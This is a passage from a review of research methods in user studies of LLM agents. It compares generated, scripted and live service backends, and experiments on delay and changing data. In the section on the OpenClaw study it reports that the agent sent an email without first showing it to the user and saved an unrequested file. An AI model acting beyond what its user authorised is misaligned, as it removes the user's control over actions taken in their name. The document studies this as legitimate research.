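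A generator can also cover up bad requests. To justify the simulation, Xu and colleagues cite findings that even the strongest commercial models they surveyed were less than 80% accurate in conversations with several tool calls, and had difficulty choosing which API to call and how to call it. These are weaknesses of the agent, so replacing the service doesn't remove them. If the agent requests hotels in the wrong city, a generator will list hotels there. If the agent sends a malformed request, a lenient generator may infer the intended request and answer it, whereas a real service would return an error.

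A made-up example shows how this confusion can distort a comparison of agents. Suppose a screen shows ten values that a participant can check, and agent A gets 5% of values wrong while agent B gets 1% wrong. If the backend's data are true, the chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, with agent A and 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 10%, with agent B. Now suppose a generator supplies the data and 20% of its values are recognisably false. A value is then right only if both the generator and the agent got it right, so the chances rise to 1 − (0.95 × 0.80)¹⁰, or 94%, and 1 − (0.99 × 0.80)¹⁰, or 90%. If people lose trust at the first error they notice, the gap between the agents shrinks from about 30 percentage points to under 4, which a study with 24 participants would be very unlikely to detect. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a backend with many visible errors would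 make good and bad agents look alike whatever the exact numbers.

A trust rating for DuetUI's prototype can be accurate and still be weak evidence about the design, because the data were invented for the experiment and a finished product would have other data with other faults. Real products also show stale prices and hotels that turn out to be full, and people may trust or distrust the product as a whole rather than the agent alone. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) describes interviews in which participants booked hotels through live chatbots. Sometimes the confirmation failed to appear, and the researchers showed a screenshot of a successful booking instead. Those participants couldn't tell which company's software had failed either, but the fault they met was part of a product that people actually use.

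### Praise for cited sources

Five DuetUI participants noticed and liked that the system cited its data sources, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that transparency is a direct way to build trust. But when services are simulated, a citation may name a website that never supplied the data beside it, and the team doesn't say what the citations pointed to. The participant whose trust collapsed was one of the five, so liking the citations didn't guarantee trust in the information.

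Experiments suggest that people respond to the presence of a citation more than to its quality. In their study of AI search, Li and Aral gave some participants answers with reference links and others the same kind of answers without them. The links raised trust, and it made no difference whether they were valid, hallucinated or broken. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and attached no links, one link or five links to each answer. One link raised trust about as much as five. Some participants unknowingly received random links, taken from the answers to other people's questions, and trusted those answers less than answers with proper links.

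The two experiments gave different results on whether bad citations reduce trust, perhaps because random links were easier to spot. Someone who asks about the moon and sees the address of a cooking site needs no expertise to notice that the link is wrong. Even in the second experiment, participants rarely checked the citations. Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over it to see the address, which happened for only 193 of 1,976 answers with links. When participants did check an answer with random links, they trusted it no more than an answer without links (7.55 against 7.73 on a ten-point scale).

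The praise for DuetUI's citations is therefore weak evidence that they would help people judge real data, because it is equally consistent with people liking the look of a source. Eight participants, including two who had praised the citations, also wanted direct links to the original pages. The researchers could not properly build or test this feature with a generated backend, because a link to the page for an invented hotel would lead nowhere or to a different hotel.

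### Which results would survive

The results about operating the interface depend least on the data. Someone who picks "plane" from a menu doesn't have to type it, whether or not the flight that comes up exists. The shorter prompts, the time saved in writing them and the rating for effortless communication would probably be similar with real services. Ease of use would probably still score higher too (it was 4.17 against 3.79), unless the real services were so slow or returned so few results that they got in the way.

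Invented data could damage trust in DuetUI more easily than in Stitch, because Stitch supplied no service data that could be wrong. DuetUI still scored ten points higher for usability, so complaints about false data can't explain its lead. But the generator may also have helped DuetUI by always finding something suitable, and we can't tell from the study which effect was larger.

The results on task satisfaction are less certain. Participants preferred DuetUI to their usual way of doing the task (3.86, against 3.38 for Stitch), and 20 of 24 said they would use it daily. Their usual way involves real shops and hotels, where rooms sell out and prices exceed budgets. DuetUI's users met these problems only if the generator included them. But real data would have prevented the accusations that DuetUI made things up, so satisfaction with a version connected to live services could be lower or higher.

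The rating for sufficient and helpful information would need a new test, because a false price can seem helpful during a three-minute task. Some of the information may still have been useful. One participant said that DuetUI brought up details and platforms they wouldn't have thought of. A reminder to compare moving companies is useful even if the three companies listed with it don't exist. Future studies could have participants rate the steps a system suggests separately from the facts it supplies, and only the rating of facts would need real data.

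Some complaints are just as hard to apply to a system with real data. The same participant disliked how DuetUI mixed content from different communities, because it was no longer clear who had posted what. If a language model wrote the posts, they had no real authors to identify. The complaint may well apply to a version that uses real people's posts, but in that case the participant was reacting to the idea of the system rather than to anything on the screen.

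Jelly's most reliable finding is probably that people wanted to reshape their panels. Of 118 requests for a specific kind of change, 86 altered the structure, for instance by adding a column, and 32 altered the data. These proportions might be different if people were about to pay for a trip and had to get the dates right.

### When false data do less harm

Generated data cause fewer problems when the participant has no outside facts to check them against and the researcher knows exactly what the agent received. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) met both conditions in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, which tested whether 300 people would notice when an agent revealed private information in a message it wrote for them. The data came from PrivacyLens, a test collection that uses an emulator based on ToolEmu to produce synthetic emails, calendars and notes. They selected six scenarios,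 with 50 people in each, and kept both the data and the agent's replies fixed.

Each participant first wrote a reply, for example a life update for colleagues on Slack. They then read the agent's version and chose between the two, or said that both were good. The researchers pointed out the sensitive details only after this choice, and asked how harmful it would be to reveal them. In their own drafts, participants revealed on average 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful. The versions they accepted revealed 55.0%, or 38.4% if "both are good" doesn't count as accepting the agent's reply.

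It hardly matters here that the calendar was invented, because nobody could look up whether the user in the scenario really had money troubles, and the question was whether the agent should mention them. The researchers could also attribute every leak, because they knew which details were in the data and had checked that the agent's reply contained all the sensitive ones. Since they used only such replies, the 55.0% shows how readily people approve a reply that leaks every sensitive detail, but not how often agents write one. Zhang and colleagues dropped responses from people who didn't find their scenario relevant, but people might still read more carefully if the secrets were their own.

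Among the 85 participants who rejected the agent's reply and gave privacy as a reason, median trust in the agent also fell, from 5 to 2 on a seven-point scale. The reason is clearer than in the DuetUI study, because the agent had actually committed the fault they objected to. But the researchers had pointed out the sensitive details before asking about trust again, so the drop partly reflects their explanation. People who read the reply in daily life, without that explanation, might lose less trust.

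A study can also generate only the parts that need to fit the individual participant. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent spoke for the participant in a group discussion with two simulated colleagues or relatives. The researchers compared nine versions of the agent, each with a separate group of people. They scripted most of what the colleagues and relatives said to keep it consistent across versions, and had GPT-4o-mini write some parts from the participant's personal information to make the discussion more realistic. This limits random variation to a few passages. But participants can easily spot an invention in these passages because they concern their own lives, so a researcher would most need to check these before the session continues.

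## User studies that used coded, scripted or live services

When a participant in the DuetUI study lost trust because of a false value, the researchers could not tell whether the generator or the agent had caused the error. Other teams avoided this problem by hard-coding the data, by scripting the agent as well, or by using live services. Two more studies mixed these approaches. One gave a real agent invented files, and the other had language models play the people who answer a participant's emails.

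### Errors that researchers can count

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited through Prolific did six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The tasks included exchanging currency, booking a TV repair and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out one action at a time by calling predefined APIs, so the backend was a coded mock. One group could only watch, a second could edit the plan, a third could correct the actions, and a fourth could do both.

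The study could not have used a live bank, because one task has the agent pay $12,000 from a savings account towards a credit card debt. The mock also let the researchers check whether a participant's trust was justified, because they had written down the correct actions for each task. They asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to give a correct outcome. An answer counted as calibrated if the participant trusted a correct plan or execution, or distrusted a wrong one.

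In the trip task, for example, the agent often chose the first suggested route, although only the second matched the request, so anyone who trusted that choice was wrong. A generator might have written different routes for each participant, and someone would then have had to judge each one.

Participants trusted most plans, whether or not they were correct. When the agent's original plan was correct, between 75% and 97% of their judgements of the plan were calibrated, depending on the task and group. When it was flawed, only 3% to 27% were. The overall average was 50%, the same score a person would get by trusting all six original plans. Neither editing the plan nor correcting the actions improved calibration. Editing made correct plans worse on average, though it helped a little with the currency task. In that task, the agent had put two trades into one step and then carried out only one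 of them. Nobody who had to accept the plan got both trades done, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. Correcting the actions clearly helped only with the trip task, where it raised the success rate from about 5% to just over 20%.

Scoring trust in this way required narrow tasks. Participants did not bring their own requests, and to override the agent, they picked an action from a prepared list and filled in the details. We therefore can't infer from the study how people would judge the way an agent handles a vague or unusual request.

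Sessions also differed, even though the mock removed variation in the service. In the group that could only watch, the TV repair succeeded for 44% of participants, although everyone had the same plan. Outcomes presumably differed because the language model inside the agent can choose different actions from the same plan.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) also removed variation in the agent's behavior. Its 48 participants supervised an agent shopping, editing a picture or playing a cooking game, all shown as a fixed series of images. Between checks, they saw a loading spinner and the words "Agent is working". They checked the work at the end of every main trial. In half of these trials, they also checked it at earlier points chosen by a mathematical model, which weighed the time a check takes against the time needed to find and redo mistakes. The planted errors came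 from failures of real agents, such as not replacing an item that was out of stock.

The extra checks reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Because the researchers controlled where each error occurred, they could also measure how the effect of checking depended on the error's position. Checking reduced task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. With a real agent, they would have needed many more runs to collect enough errors in each position.

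The time saved depends heavily on how long the agent takes to execute each step, which the researchers set in advance at 20 seconds for shopping and 10 for the other tasks. Execution accounted for 78% of the average time. With a faster agent, mistakes would take less time to redo, so early checks would save less. At the average time, the six main trials would take about 25 minutes, but sessions lasted about 15, so some of the waiting time may have been calculated without participants actually waiting.

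Every main trial also contained an error. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the shopping agent has an 87.5% chance of getting each of its eight steps right. At that rate, 34% of runs (0.875⁸) would have no errors, and the figures for the other two tasks are similar. Extra checks only add time to an error-free run, so the average saving over all runs would probably be smaller than 13.5%. Better agents would reduce it further. In the team's simulation of a 16-step task, an agent that gets 99% of steps right needs just one check, at the end.

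Scripted errors also have to be ones that everyone recognises as errors. Before the main study, the team watched eight people use three real agents on five tasks each. In two of the hotel bookings, participants did not identify an error because it was unclear what counted as one. For example, the agent sometimes picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, a choice people can reasonably disagree about. The main study left out such cases, which made the timing results cleaner and the supervision easier than it would often be in real use.

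### Emails to invented people

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave a real agent folders of made-up documents and a test email account. Twenty computer science undergraduates used the agent, OpenClaw, which is open source, runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Participants had it find a tuition deadline, email a professor, compare three internship offers, plan two days and check which version of an assignment to submit.

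Participants trusted the agent least in the email task, rating their trust at 3.10 out of 5, against 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. They also wanted it to ask before acting more than in the other tasks (4.65, against 2.40 to 2.85). OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them first, and all 20 participants mentioned this when asked what was most confusing or risky. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for users' reaction when an agent competently does something they would not have authorised.

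The agent also did things that the researchers had not asked participants to look out for. In the planning task, it saved the schedule as a file as well as showing it, and eight participants wrote that this surprised them. The agent did this on its own, whereas a scripted agent would create the extra file only if a researcher had planned it. Because the folders were invented, the file could not harm anyone's own work.

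Some participants probably disliked the email itself, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the lost trust. Participants rated the email task as the least successful, at 3.70, compared with 4.30 or more for the others. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, with the email task second, so it is hard to separate the effect of the email from the effect of the order.

The team argues that real stakes would have made the reaction stronger, since participants knew the email went to a test account and still objected. That seems right for the email, but the lack of real stakes is more of a problem for the claim that irreversible actions reduce trust more than high stakes do. This claim rests mainly on comparing the email with the assignment check, the high-stakes task, which still got a trust rating of 3.80. Nobody's grade depended on the assignment, and the agent only named a file,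 which the participant could then inspect. A student about to hand in a real thesis might have been far more cautious. The researchers also warn that the two tasks differ in several ways and that their design can't isolate the cause.

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also simulated email replies, whereas the professor in the previous study only had to receive an email. The system helps someone organise a seminar series by tracking who has answered, proposing the next step and drafting emails. In the laboratory study, ten participants each scheduled four speakers on four dates, then repeated the task with new speakers the next day. The researchers wrote a short description of each speaker, such as one who is slow to answer. GPT-4o used the description to write that speaker's emails, so the generated backend produced people's replies instead of hotel data.

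The simulation's main benefit was speed. A simulated day took one or two minutes, so participants soon met problems that might otherwise have taken weeks to come up, such as a speaker who wanted to reschedule or asked for travel money. When its rules didn't cover a request, the system paused, asked the participant what to do and turned the answer into a new rule.

Participants' comfort with letting the system draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8 on a seven-point scale. Their comfort with letting it send them as well rose from about 3 to only 4.3. The OpenClaw study found the same reluctance with a different agent and a different kind of simulation, so it is less likely that either backend caused the reluctance. Participants were reluctant even though no real person would receive the emails, so they would probably also be reluctant with their real inboxes.

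Participants rated the simulation's realism at 5.90 out of 7 on the first day and 6.75 on the second. However, half of them had little or no experience of coordinating other people, and Long and colleagues did not compare the generated replies with real correspondence, so the ratings show only that participants found the replies believable. An invented professor is also much harder to detect than an invented hotel, because there is nothing to look up.

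Two PhD students with experience organising academic events then connected the same system to Gmail and used it to invite real speakers.

| | Simulated speakers | Real speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Ten, half with little or no experience of coordination | Two experienced organisers |
| Task | Four speakers and four dates, twice | Three events with 6, 10 and 11 invited speakers |
| Duration | 40 minutes each time | 4, 7 and 12 days |
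| Preparation | Introduction and setup | At least two practice sessions, over two hours in total, with simulated versions of real candidates |
| Evidence | Repeated questionnaires, interviews and logs | Regular conversations and logs |
| Result | More comfort with delegating, less with sending than with drafting | Rules from practice worked in predictable cases and needed changes in others |

Both organisers found the system useful. One said that the simulation "cannot be skipped", but went back to it during the real events because "real life is super complex". Real speakers' replies raised situations that the practice sessions had not covered, and the organisers had to keep adjusting the rules and the tone of the emails.

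Long and colleagues conclude that what users and the system learn in simulation transfers to live coordination, but the evidence is thin. Both organisers had practised in simulation, so there was no comparison with organisers who had not, and they approved every action before the system took it. The deployments are more informative about what the simulation left out. Even practising with simulated speakers modelled on real candidates did not prepare the organisers for everything the real candidates wrote. The researchers also note that rules learned from invented speakers may partly reflect their own assumptions about how invitees behave.

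### Problems on live websites

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026), 31 participants who were new to agents used two commercial products on the live web: Manus and Operator, which OpenAI has since built into ChatGPT Agent. Each participant did two of three tasks during a one-hour video call, commenting aloud as they worked. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday to a place of their choice, make slides for a talk on any topic, and work out how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

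The researchers had chosen simple tasks and tested them beforehand, and participants generally completed them, but 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator frequently failed to connect to online presentation software. It repeatedly prompted people to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, which one participant described as "throwing the job back at me". Another participant did not want to give Operator access to a Google account.

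When Operator got stuck, it generally froze without an error message. Participants had to guess why, and they blamed incompatible websites, their computers' security settings, or themselves. One participant had not noticed that anything was failing.

A simulated backend could easily have hidden most of this. Researchers who build a slide editor for a study have no reason to make it block the agent or require a real password, so participants wouldn't have to work out why the screen had frozen or decide whether to trust the agent with their account. If the agent calls a generated API instead of operating a website, it also avoids the slow clicking that participants in the live study thought took far longer than searching for themselves.

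One participant noticed that Manus had recommended courses that do not exist, even though it had searched the web. With a generated course catalogue, participants could not have told whether the mistake came from Manus or from the data.

Other complaints did not depend on the services. Participants were unsure how much detail to put into their first request, found the agents' progress reports overwhelming, and wanted a pause button. Some objected that the agent had not asked about their preferences, such as whether they wanted one bed or two. Researchers could find these problems just as well with simulated services, and could repeat the session with the same data after changing the interface.

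The hidden problems can also affect which agent looks better. On the usual 100-point usability questionnaire, the two agents scored as follows.

| Task | Operator | Manus | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 | 0.043 |
| Budget | 84.2 | 71.2 | 0.184 |
| Slides | 69.8 | 90.6 | 0.012 |

Operator's low score for slides may be largely due to its trouble with external websites, whereas Manus could write slides itself as web pages. The gap might have been much smaller if both agents had used a simulated slide editor that they could access without trouble. That would have been a fairer test of how well each agent designs slides, but it would have misled someone deciding which product to use. The figures are only a rough guide because each score comes from 9 to 13 people, some of whom rated the same task with both agents.

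Live services also made the sessions hard to compare and impossible to repeat exactly. Participants chose different topics and encountered different websites. When an agent stopped, the interviewer asked participants what they thought was happening, which may have changed how they dealt with the failure. A team that wanted to test a clearer error message would have had to wait until another website blocked the agent.

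Researchers can combine approaches within a project. Zhou and colleagues first observed failures of real agents, then planted similar ones in a scripted session. A team could do the same with the problems from the live study by adding a sign-in page at the third step, or a block that stops every participant's agent at the same point. They could then test whether an error message keeps people from blaming themselves. But they can only script a problem they already know about, so the live trial has to come first.

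### How the designs compare

| Study | Control | Freedom of requests | Realism | Personal stakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded tools (He and colleagues) | Tools and correct actions fixed, agent's choices vary | Set tasks; some could edit plans or choose listed actions | Everyday tasks with invented accounts | A bonus of 5p for each good plan or correct result | Programming the tools and grading edited plans; 248 people for 30 to 40 minutes |
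| Scripted agent (Zhou and colleagues) | Data, errors and agent's timing fixed | Participants only check and correct | Errors copied from real agents | None beyond a fixed $5 | Preparing every screen and a pilot with ten people; 48 short sessions |
| Real agent, invented files (Pochampally and colleagues) | Same files and task order, agent free to act | Set tasks, written to the agent in a chat | Real agent and real file changes | No real grade or recipient | Preparing the files; twenty 45-minute sessions |
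| Simulated correspondents (Long and colleagues) | Same kinds of speakers, replies vary | Own rules and edits within one scheduling task | Believable replies and compressed time | No real recipient | Model fees; 2.5 hours per participant |
| Real correspondents (Long and colleagues) | Very little | The organiser's own event | Real people and real delays | The organiser's standing with the speakers | Practice plus 4 to 12 days per event |
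| Live websites (Shome and colleagues) | Agent and type of task | Own destination, topic or goals | Real products and websites | Own tastes and sometimes own account | 31 one-hour interviews that nobody can repeat exactly |

Control tends to fall as realism rises, but the OpenClaw study used a real agent and still gave everyone the same files. Showing participants a sum of money also doesn't give them a personal stake in it. He and colleagues consider their bonus sufficient to produce realistic behaviour, but participants could lose only a few pence by mishandling a $12,000 payment. They may well have approved plans that they would have read more carefully if the savings had been theirs. The team says that more work is needed on how its findings would change in real environments.

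Generated data let Jelly's participants choose their own tasks without any live service. But that free choice left the researchers with no list of correct answers, so they could not have calculated calibrated trust in the same way.

Differences in results between these studies cannot be attributed to the backend, because the participants, agents, tasks and questions also differed. Average trust in the agent was 3.52 out of 5 with the coded tools and 3.10 for OpenClaw's email. The first figure comes from Prolific users who rated a GPT-3.5 agent after six tasks, and the second comes from computer science students who had just watched a newer agent send an email without asking. Any of these differences could account for the gap, so it does not show that a real agent reduces trust.

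None of the five studies compared live and simulated services using the same agent, the same tasks and comparable groups of people. DoubleAgents comes closest because people used the same system with both simulated and real correspondents. But the real events had different users, more speakers, longer delays and no repeated questionnaire, so it's impossible to tell from them how much the simulated replies raised or lowered people's comfort with delegating.

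The OpenClaw study's assignment check would be a good place to start such a comparison, because it only requires reading files. Half of the students could use the invented folder and the other half a copy of their own coursework shortly before a deadline, with the same agent and the same questions. If trust were clearly lower in the second group, a study that used only invented files would miss the effect of real stakes.

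## Experiments on delay and changing data

Researchers simulate services to keep slow replies and changing data out of a comparison, but none of the user studies described so far measured how much these would have harmed the comparison. Other experiments have deliberately varied the delay, and people who test agents automatically have recorded how often live services change or fail. Their results suggest that an unreliable service harms a comparison most when it affects the two designs differently.

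### Longer waits and better ratings

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people in the United States a chat window connected to GPT-4o. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest of the text followed at the same pace for everyone. About half the participants did creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and the others did advice tasks, such as helping someone weigh a promotion against a new job. Each person did three tasks with the same delay and then rated the answers on seven-point scales.

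The 2-second group rated the answers less thoughtful (5.76) than the 9-second group (6.09) and the 20-second group (6.11) did. It also rated them less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). The 20-second group's usefulness ratings did not differ significantly from those of either other group. The same model wrote all the answers, so participants gave lower ratings to answers of the same quality when they arrived after only 2 seconds.

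Participants' comments suggest a reason, as 43 of the 140 who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Tan and colleagues connect this with the effort heuristic, the habit of judging something's quality by the effort that seems to have gone into it. An answer that starts after two seconds gives little sign of effort. But 63 of the 140 said the delay made little or no difference to them. Some suspected a fault, including one person in the 20-second group who wrote that the wait "made me question if my internet cut off".

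Delay had no significant effect on trust, workload or the number of prompts people sent. Task type did affect the number of prompts, which averaged 6.20 per person for creation and 5.14 for advice. The trust result matters most here because many agent studies measure trust, but it doesn't rule out an effect. With about 80 people per delay, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, as large as the effect on thoughtfulness.

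The positive results are not very firm either. Tan and colleagues asked for seven ratings of the answers, and the more ratings a study has, the more likely it is that at least one will differ by chance. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by seven. This raises the p-value for the overall effect of delay on thoughtfulness from 0.007 to 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the p-value for the effect on usefulness from 0.028 to about 0.20.

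### What a third of a point does to a comparison

Average thoughtfulness scores at delays of 2 and 9 seconds differed by 0.33 points. The standard deviations in those two groups were 1.18 and 0.90, or about 1.05 combined. The difference is therefore about 0.31 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call a small effect.

A difference in delay can still lead a study to the wrong conclusion. Suppose that a chat window and a page of cards are equally good, but the chat window answers after 2 seconds and the cards after 9. If the delay has the same effect as it did for Tan and colleagues, the cards will score 0.33 points higher on average. With 12 people per design, the difference would be statistically significant about 11% of the time, instead of the 5% expected when there is no difference. With 120 people per design, this rises to about 68%, so recruiting more participants makes the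 wrong conclusion more likely. If the chat window were actually better by 0.33 points, the delay would hide its advantage.

Now suppose that the delays vary just as much but are the same for both designs, with half of each group waiting 2 seconds and the other half 9. The expected difference between the designs is zero. Ratings within each group spread out slightly more, because the average ratings of the two halves differ by 0.33. This adds 0.165², or 0.027, to a variance of 1.10 and raises the standard deviation from 1.05 to 1.06. About 2.5% more participants would offset this, which is less than one person in a study of 24, so random delay within this range is hardly worth removing.

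Unequal delay can arise even when the service works properly. The chat window might need one call, while the page of cards needs four in a row, for rooms, photos, reviews and a map. If every call takes two seconds, one group waits two seconds and the other eight. Frozen data served with a fixed delay of two seconds per call would produce the same gap, so a researcher who wants equal waits has to fix the total delay for each participant's request instead. A researcher testing which layout people understand better should equalise the waits, but one choosing a product to release should probably keep the extra six seconds, since customers will have to wait for them too.

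### Evidence that delay does harm

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk aloud to nine characters in virtual reality, who began to answer after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. When the characters gave no sign of activity during the wait, participants rated them lower on competence, engagement and general impression after the longest delay than after the shortest. Of the 54 participants, 31 named a favourite character that had answered after 1.5 seconds, and 33 named a least favourite that had taken 6.5 seconds. About 18 would be expected by chance in each case.

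A few extra seconds raised ratings in one experiment and lowered them in the other. One likely reason is that silence is more awkward in a spoken conversation than in a chat window. Another is that each participant in the virtual reality experiment experienced all three delays and could compare them, while Tan and colleagues' participants experienced only one. If that matters, delay would lower ratings more in studies where each participant tries both designs, as in the DuetUI study.

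Chen and colleagues also examined 324,029 conversations from ordinary use of the French chatbot comparison site described earlier, in which both answers were newly written. An answer that took longer than usual for its length did not win more votes. The estimated effect of doubling the time ranges from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. This doesn't contradict the finding on thoughtfulness, because the site displays both answers only once both models have started. A long wait for the first word therefore delays both answers, so it can't lead users to prefer one over the other.

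Each doubling of the waiting time made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were about one or two minutes. That may be why Tan and colleagues, who tested delays of up to 20 seconds and required people to finish their tasks, saw no change in prompting. In a second dataset, from everyday ChatGPT use, most of the drop came between the fastest replies and slightly slower ones, so there is no single threshold below which waiting is harmless. A study that counts how often people come back with another request should keep waits equal even when they are short.

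### From a chat window to an agent

These figures are a poor basis for correcting the results of an agent study, for instance by subtracting 0.33 points from the slower design. Tan and colleagues tested a chatbot that wrote text. People can easily interpret a pause before advice as thinking, but they may blame a pause before a list of hotel prices on a slow server. The chat window also showed only a pulsing cursor during the wait, while many agents list their steps as they work, which could make the effort more visible or draw attention to the delay.

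Agents also make people wait many times in one task, sometimes for minutes. Tan and colleagues expect that for longer, delegated work, the length of a delay may matter less than how the system presents it and fits it into the person's day. Their participants had no deadline, had everything they needed on one screen, and already used AI assistants at least once a month. Someone trying to book the last room before a colleague would probably be less patient. The experiments still give researchers good reason to keep delays equal, because delay can raise or lower ratings.

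### Keeping the delay steady with real data

Tan and colleagues' method of setting the delay would also work with a live service. Their server sent each prompt to the model immediately, held the answer until the assigned moment, then released it at 25 tokens a second. In a hotel study, the server could send the search immediately, receive real prices after 1.3 seconds, and display them after 6 seconds. This technique, called buffering, cannot speed up a slow reply, so the fixed wait has to be longer than nearly all the real ones.

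In the 2026 version of *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat*, Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann used automated browsers in place of participants to measure reply delays in Simple Chat, a chat window that researchers can embed in online surveys. When the window displayed text as it arrived, the first characters appeared after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds, depending mainly on the model and its provider. When it held the text back until the answer was complete, the median was 1.29 to 3.09 seconds.

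The slowest 5% of replies varied far more. With text displayed as it arrived, they took at least 0.67 seconds in the best combination of model, device and number of users, and at least 20.30 seconds in the worst. A two-second buffer would hide almost all the variation in the best combination. In the worst, a participant who makes 15 requests would have a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of waiting more than 20 seconds at least once, if slow replies occur independently. Running up to 20 chats at once made little difference, so testing several models before the study is likely to help more than spacing out the participants.

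Simulating the hotel service wouldn't remove these delays, which come from the agent's own model, and long waits remained in the DuetUI study too.

The speed at which text appears is easier to control. Complete replies in Simple Chat took a median of 12.5 to 16.1 seconds to appear, mostly because the window reveals one character every 20 milliseconds, a setting that researchers can change. They should also check the speed that participants actually see. The French site's programmers meant to display stored answers in small pieces, with pauses, so they would look newly written. Chen and colleagues found that a server fault cut the pauses short, so the median stored answer was complete after 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new one. This caused a loss of votes that was unrelated to the text.

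Some teams let the delay vary and check afterwards that it was similar across conditions. Arora, Lodha and Siddharth (2026), in *Wait for It*, had 18 people talk to a character in virtual reality whose answers came from a commercial model over the internet. They compared four ways of filling the wait, such as a loading icon or a thinking gesture. Each person tried all four in random order, and the system logged every response time. Individual waits ranged from about 1.5 to 4 seconds, but the averages for the four conditions were between 1.92 and 2.02 seconds.

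Arora and colleagues argue that delay didn't favour one condition because a test found no significant difference between those averages (p = 0.769). With 18 people, the test could have missed a real difference. The largest gap was a tenth of a second, which is better evidence for their claim. They add that the fluctuation may have made their results less precise, and recommend running the model on local hardware. Maslych and colleagues had run everything except the speech synthesis in their laboratory. Their basic response time averaged 1.47 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and they added to it to produce the longer delays.

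A researcher can also exclude sessions in which the delay was off target. Tan and colleagues dropped everyone whose median wait exceeded the assigned one by more than 20%. This removed 63 of the 309 people with usable logs, about a fifth. Losing that share would be a serious problem in a study of 24 people. The rule is also stricter for fast conditions in absolute terms. It allows an overrun of 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group and 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so the same slow connection could disqualify a person from one group and not from the other. The remaining groups may then differ in more than their delay. Reporting the results with and without the excluded sessions would show whether the exclusions affect them.

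### How much live services change

The measurements of changing data come from automated tests without human participants. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) recorded agents completing tasks with live tools and later repeated 246 of these recordings on the same services. Only 33% of the recorded effects came back identical. Among the calls that still completed, 67% returned something different, while just 0.4% had broken. Some of these differences would hardly matter to a participant, for example if a page showed 4,015 visitors instead of 4,012.

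Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, come closer to measuring changes that matter. They had agents do 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a flat to rent, and scored the results partly by checking the agents' claims against the web pages they cited. When they rescored the same results later, the average had fallen from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30, as prices, review counts and available dates changed.

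When the team had three agents do the tasks afresh a month apart and scored each run promptly, scores did not decline systematically and the agents' ranking stayed the same. This suggests that live data can support a stable comparison of two designs in a user study lasting several weeks, if both designs get fresh data. Recorded data become less accurate as a study goes on, so a participant who looks up a recorded hotel price on day 20 is more likely to find it wrong than one who looks it up on day 1.

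*PersonaTrail* (2026) offers further reassurance about live websites. Across three repeated evaluations, agents' success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.4 percentage points, while the smallest gap between its own method and a rival was 8.2 points. But each evaluation covered up to 2,524 requests, and noise from many separate disturbances shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. If 24 people did three tasks each, there would be only 72 sessions, and the same disturbances could produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 × √(2,524 / 72), or 8 points. This estimate assumes the disturbances are independent, and an outage that affected everyone at once would be worse.

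Over longer periods, the tasks themselves stop working. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from an older collection in *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. Han (2026) tried 100 public tasks in *WebFovea* and found 13 reference answers that were outdated or used a different definition, plus 16 websites that were unreachable from the test network. A three-week user study would lose far fewer tasks, so these figures are more relevant to someone who wants to repeat the study two years later.

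The number of tasks counted as outdated also depends on who judges them. *RMSWeb* (2026) excludes 55 of 643 tasks as outdated beyond repair, basing its selection on an earlier one by the makers of the agent Browser Use. They had also dropped 55 tasks as impossible, but according to *Emergence WebVoyager*, many of these were difficult but possible. Another team made tasks easier, for example by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars where the original task required five. Researchers who repair a user study's tasks halfway through could likewise make the second half easier than the first.

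Failures can also become more frequent as testing goes on. In *Back to Basics* (2026), websites checked for bots more often as the number of requests from one address rose, so the team waited two minutes between sessions on the same site. It still had to drop nine websites that blocked its network. A user study that sends a browser agent to the same booking site for each participant could have the same problem, and the agent would then work less well for later participants.

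### When changing data favours one design

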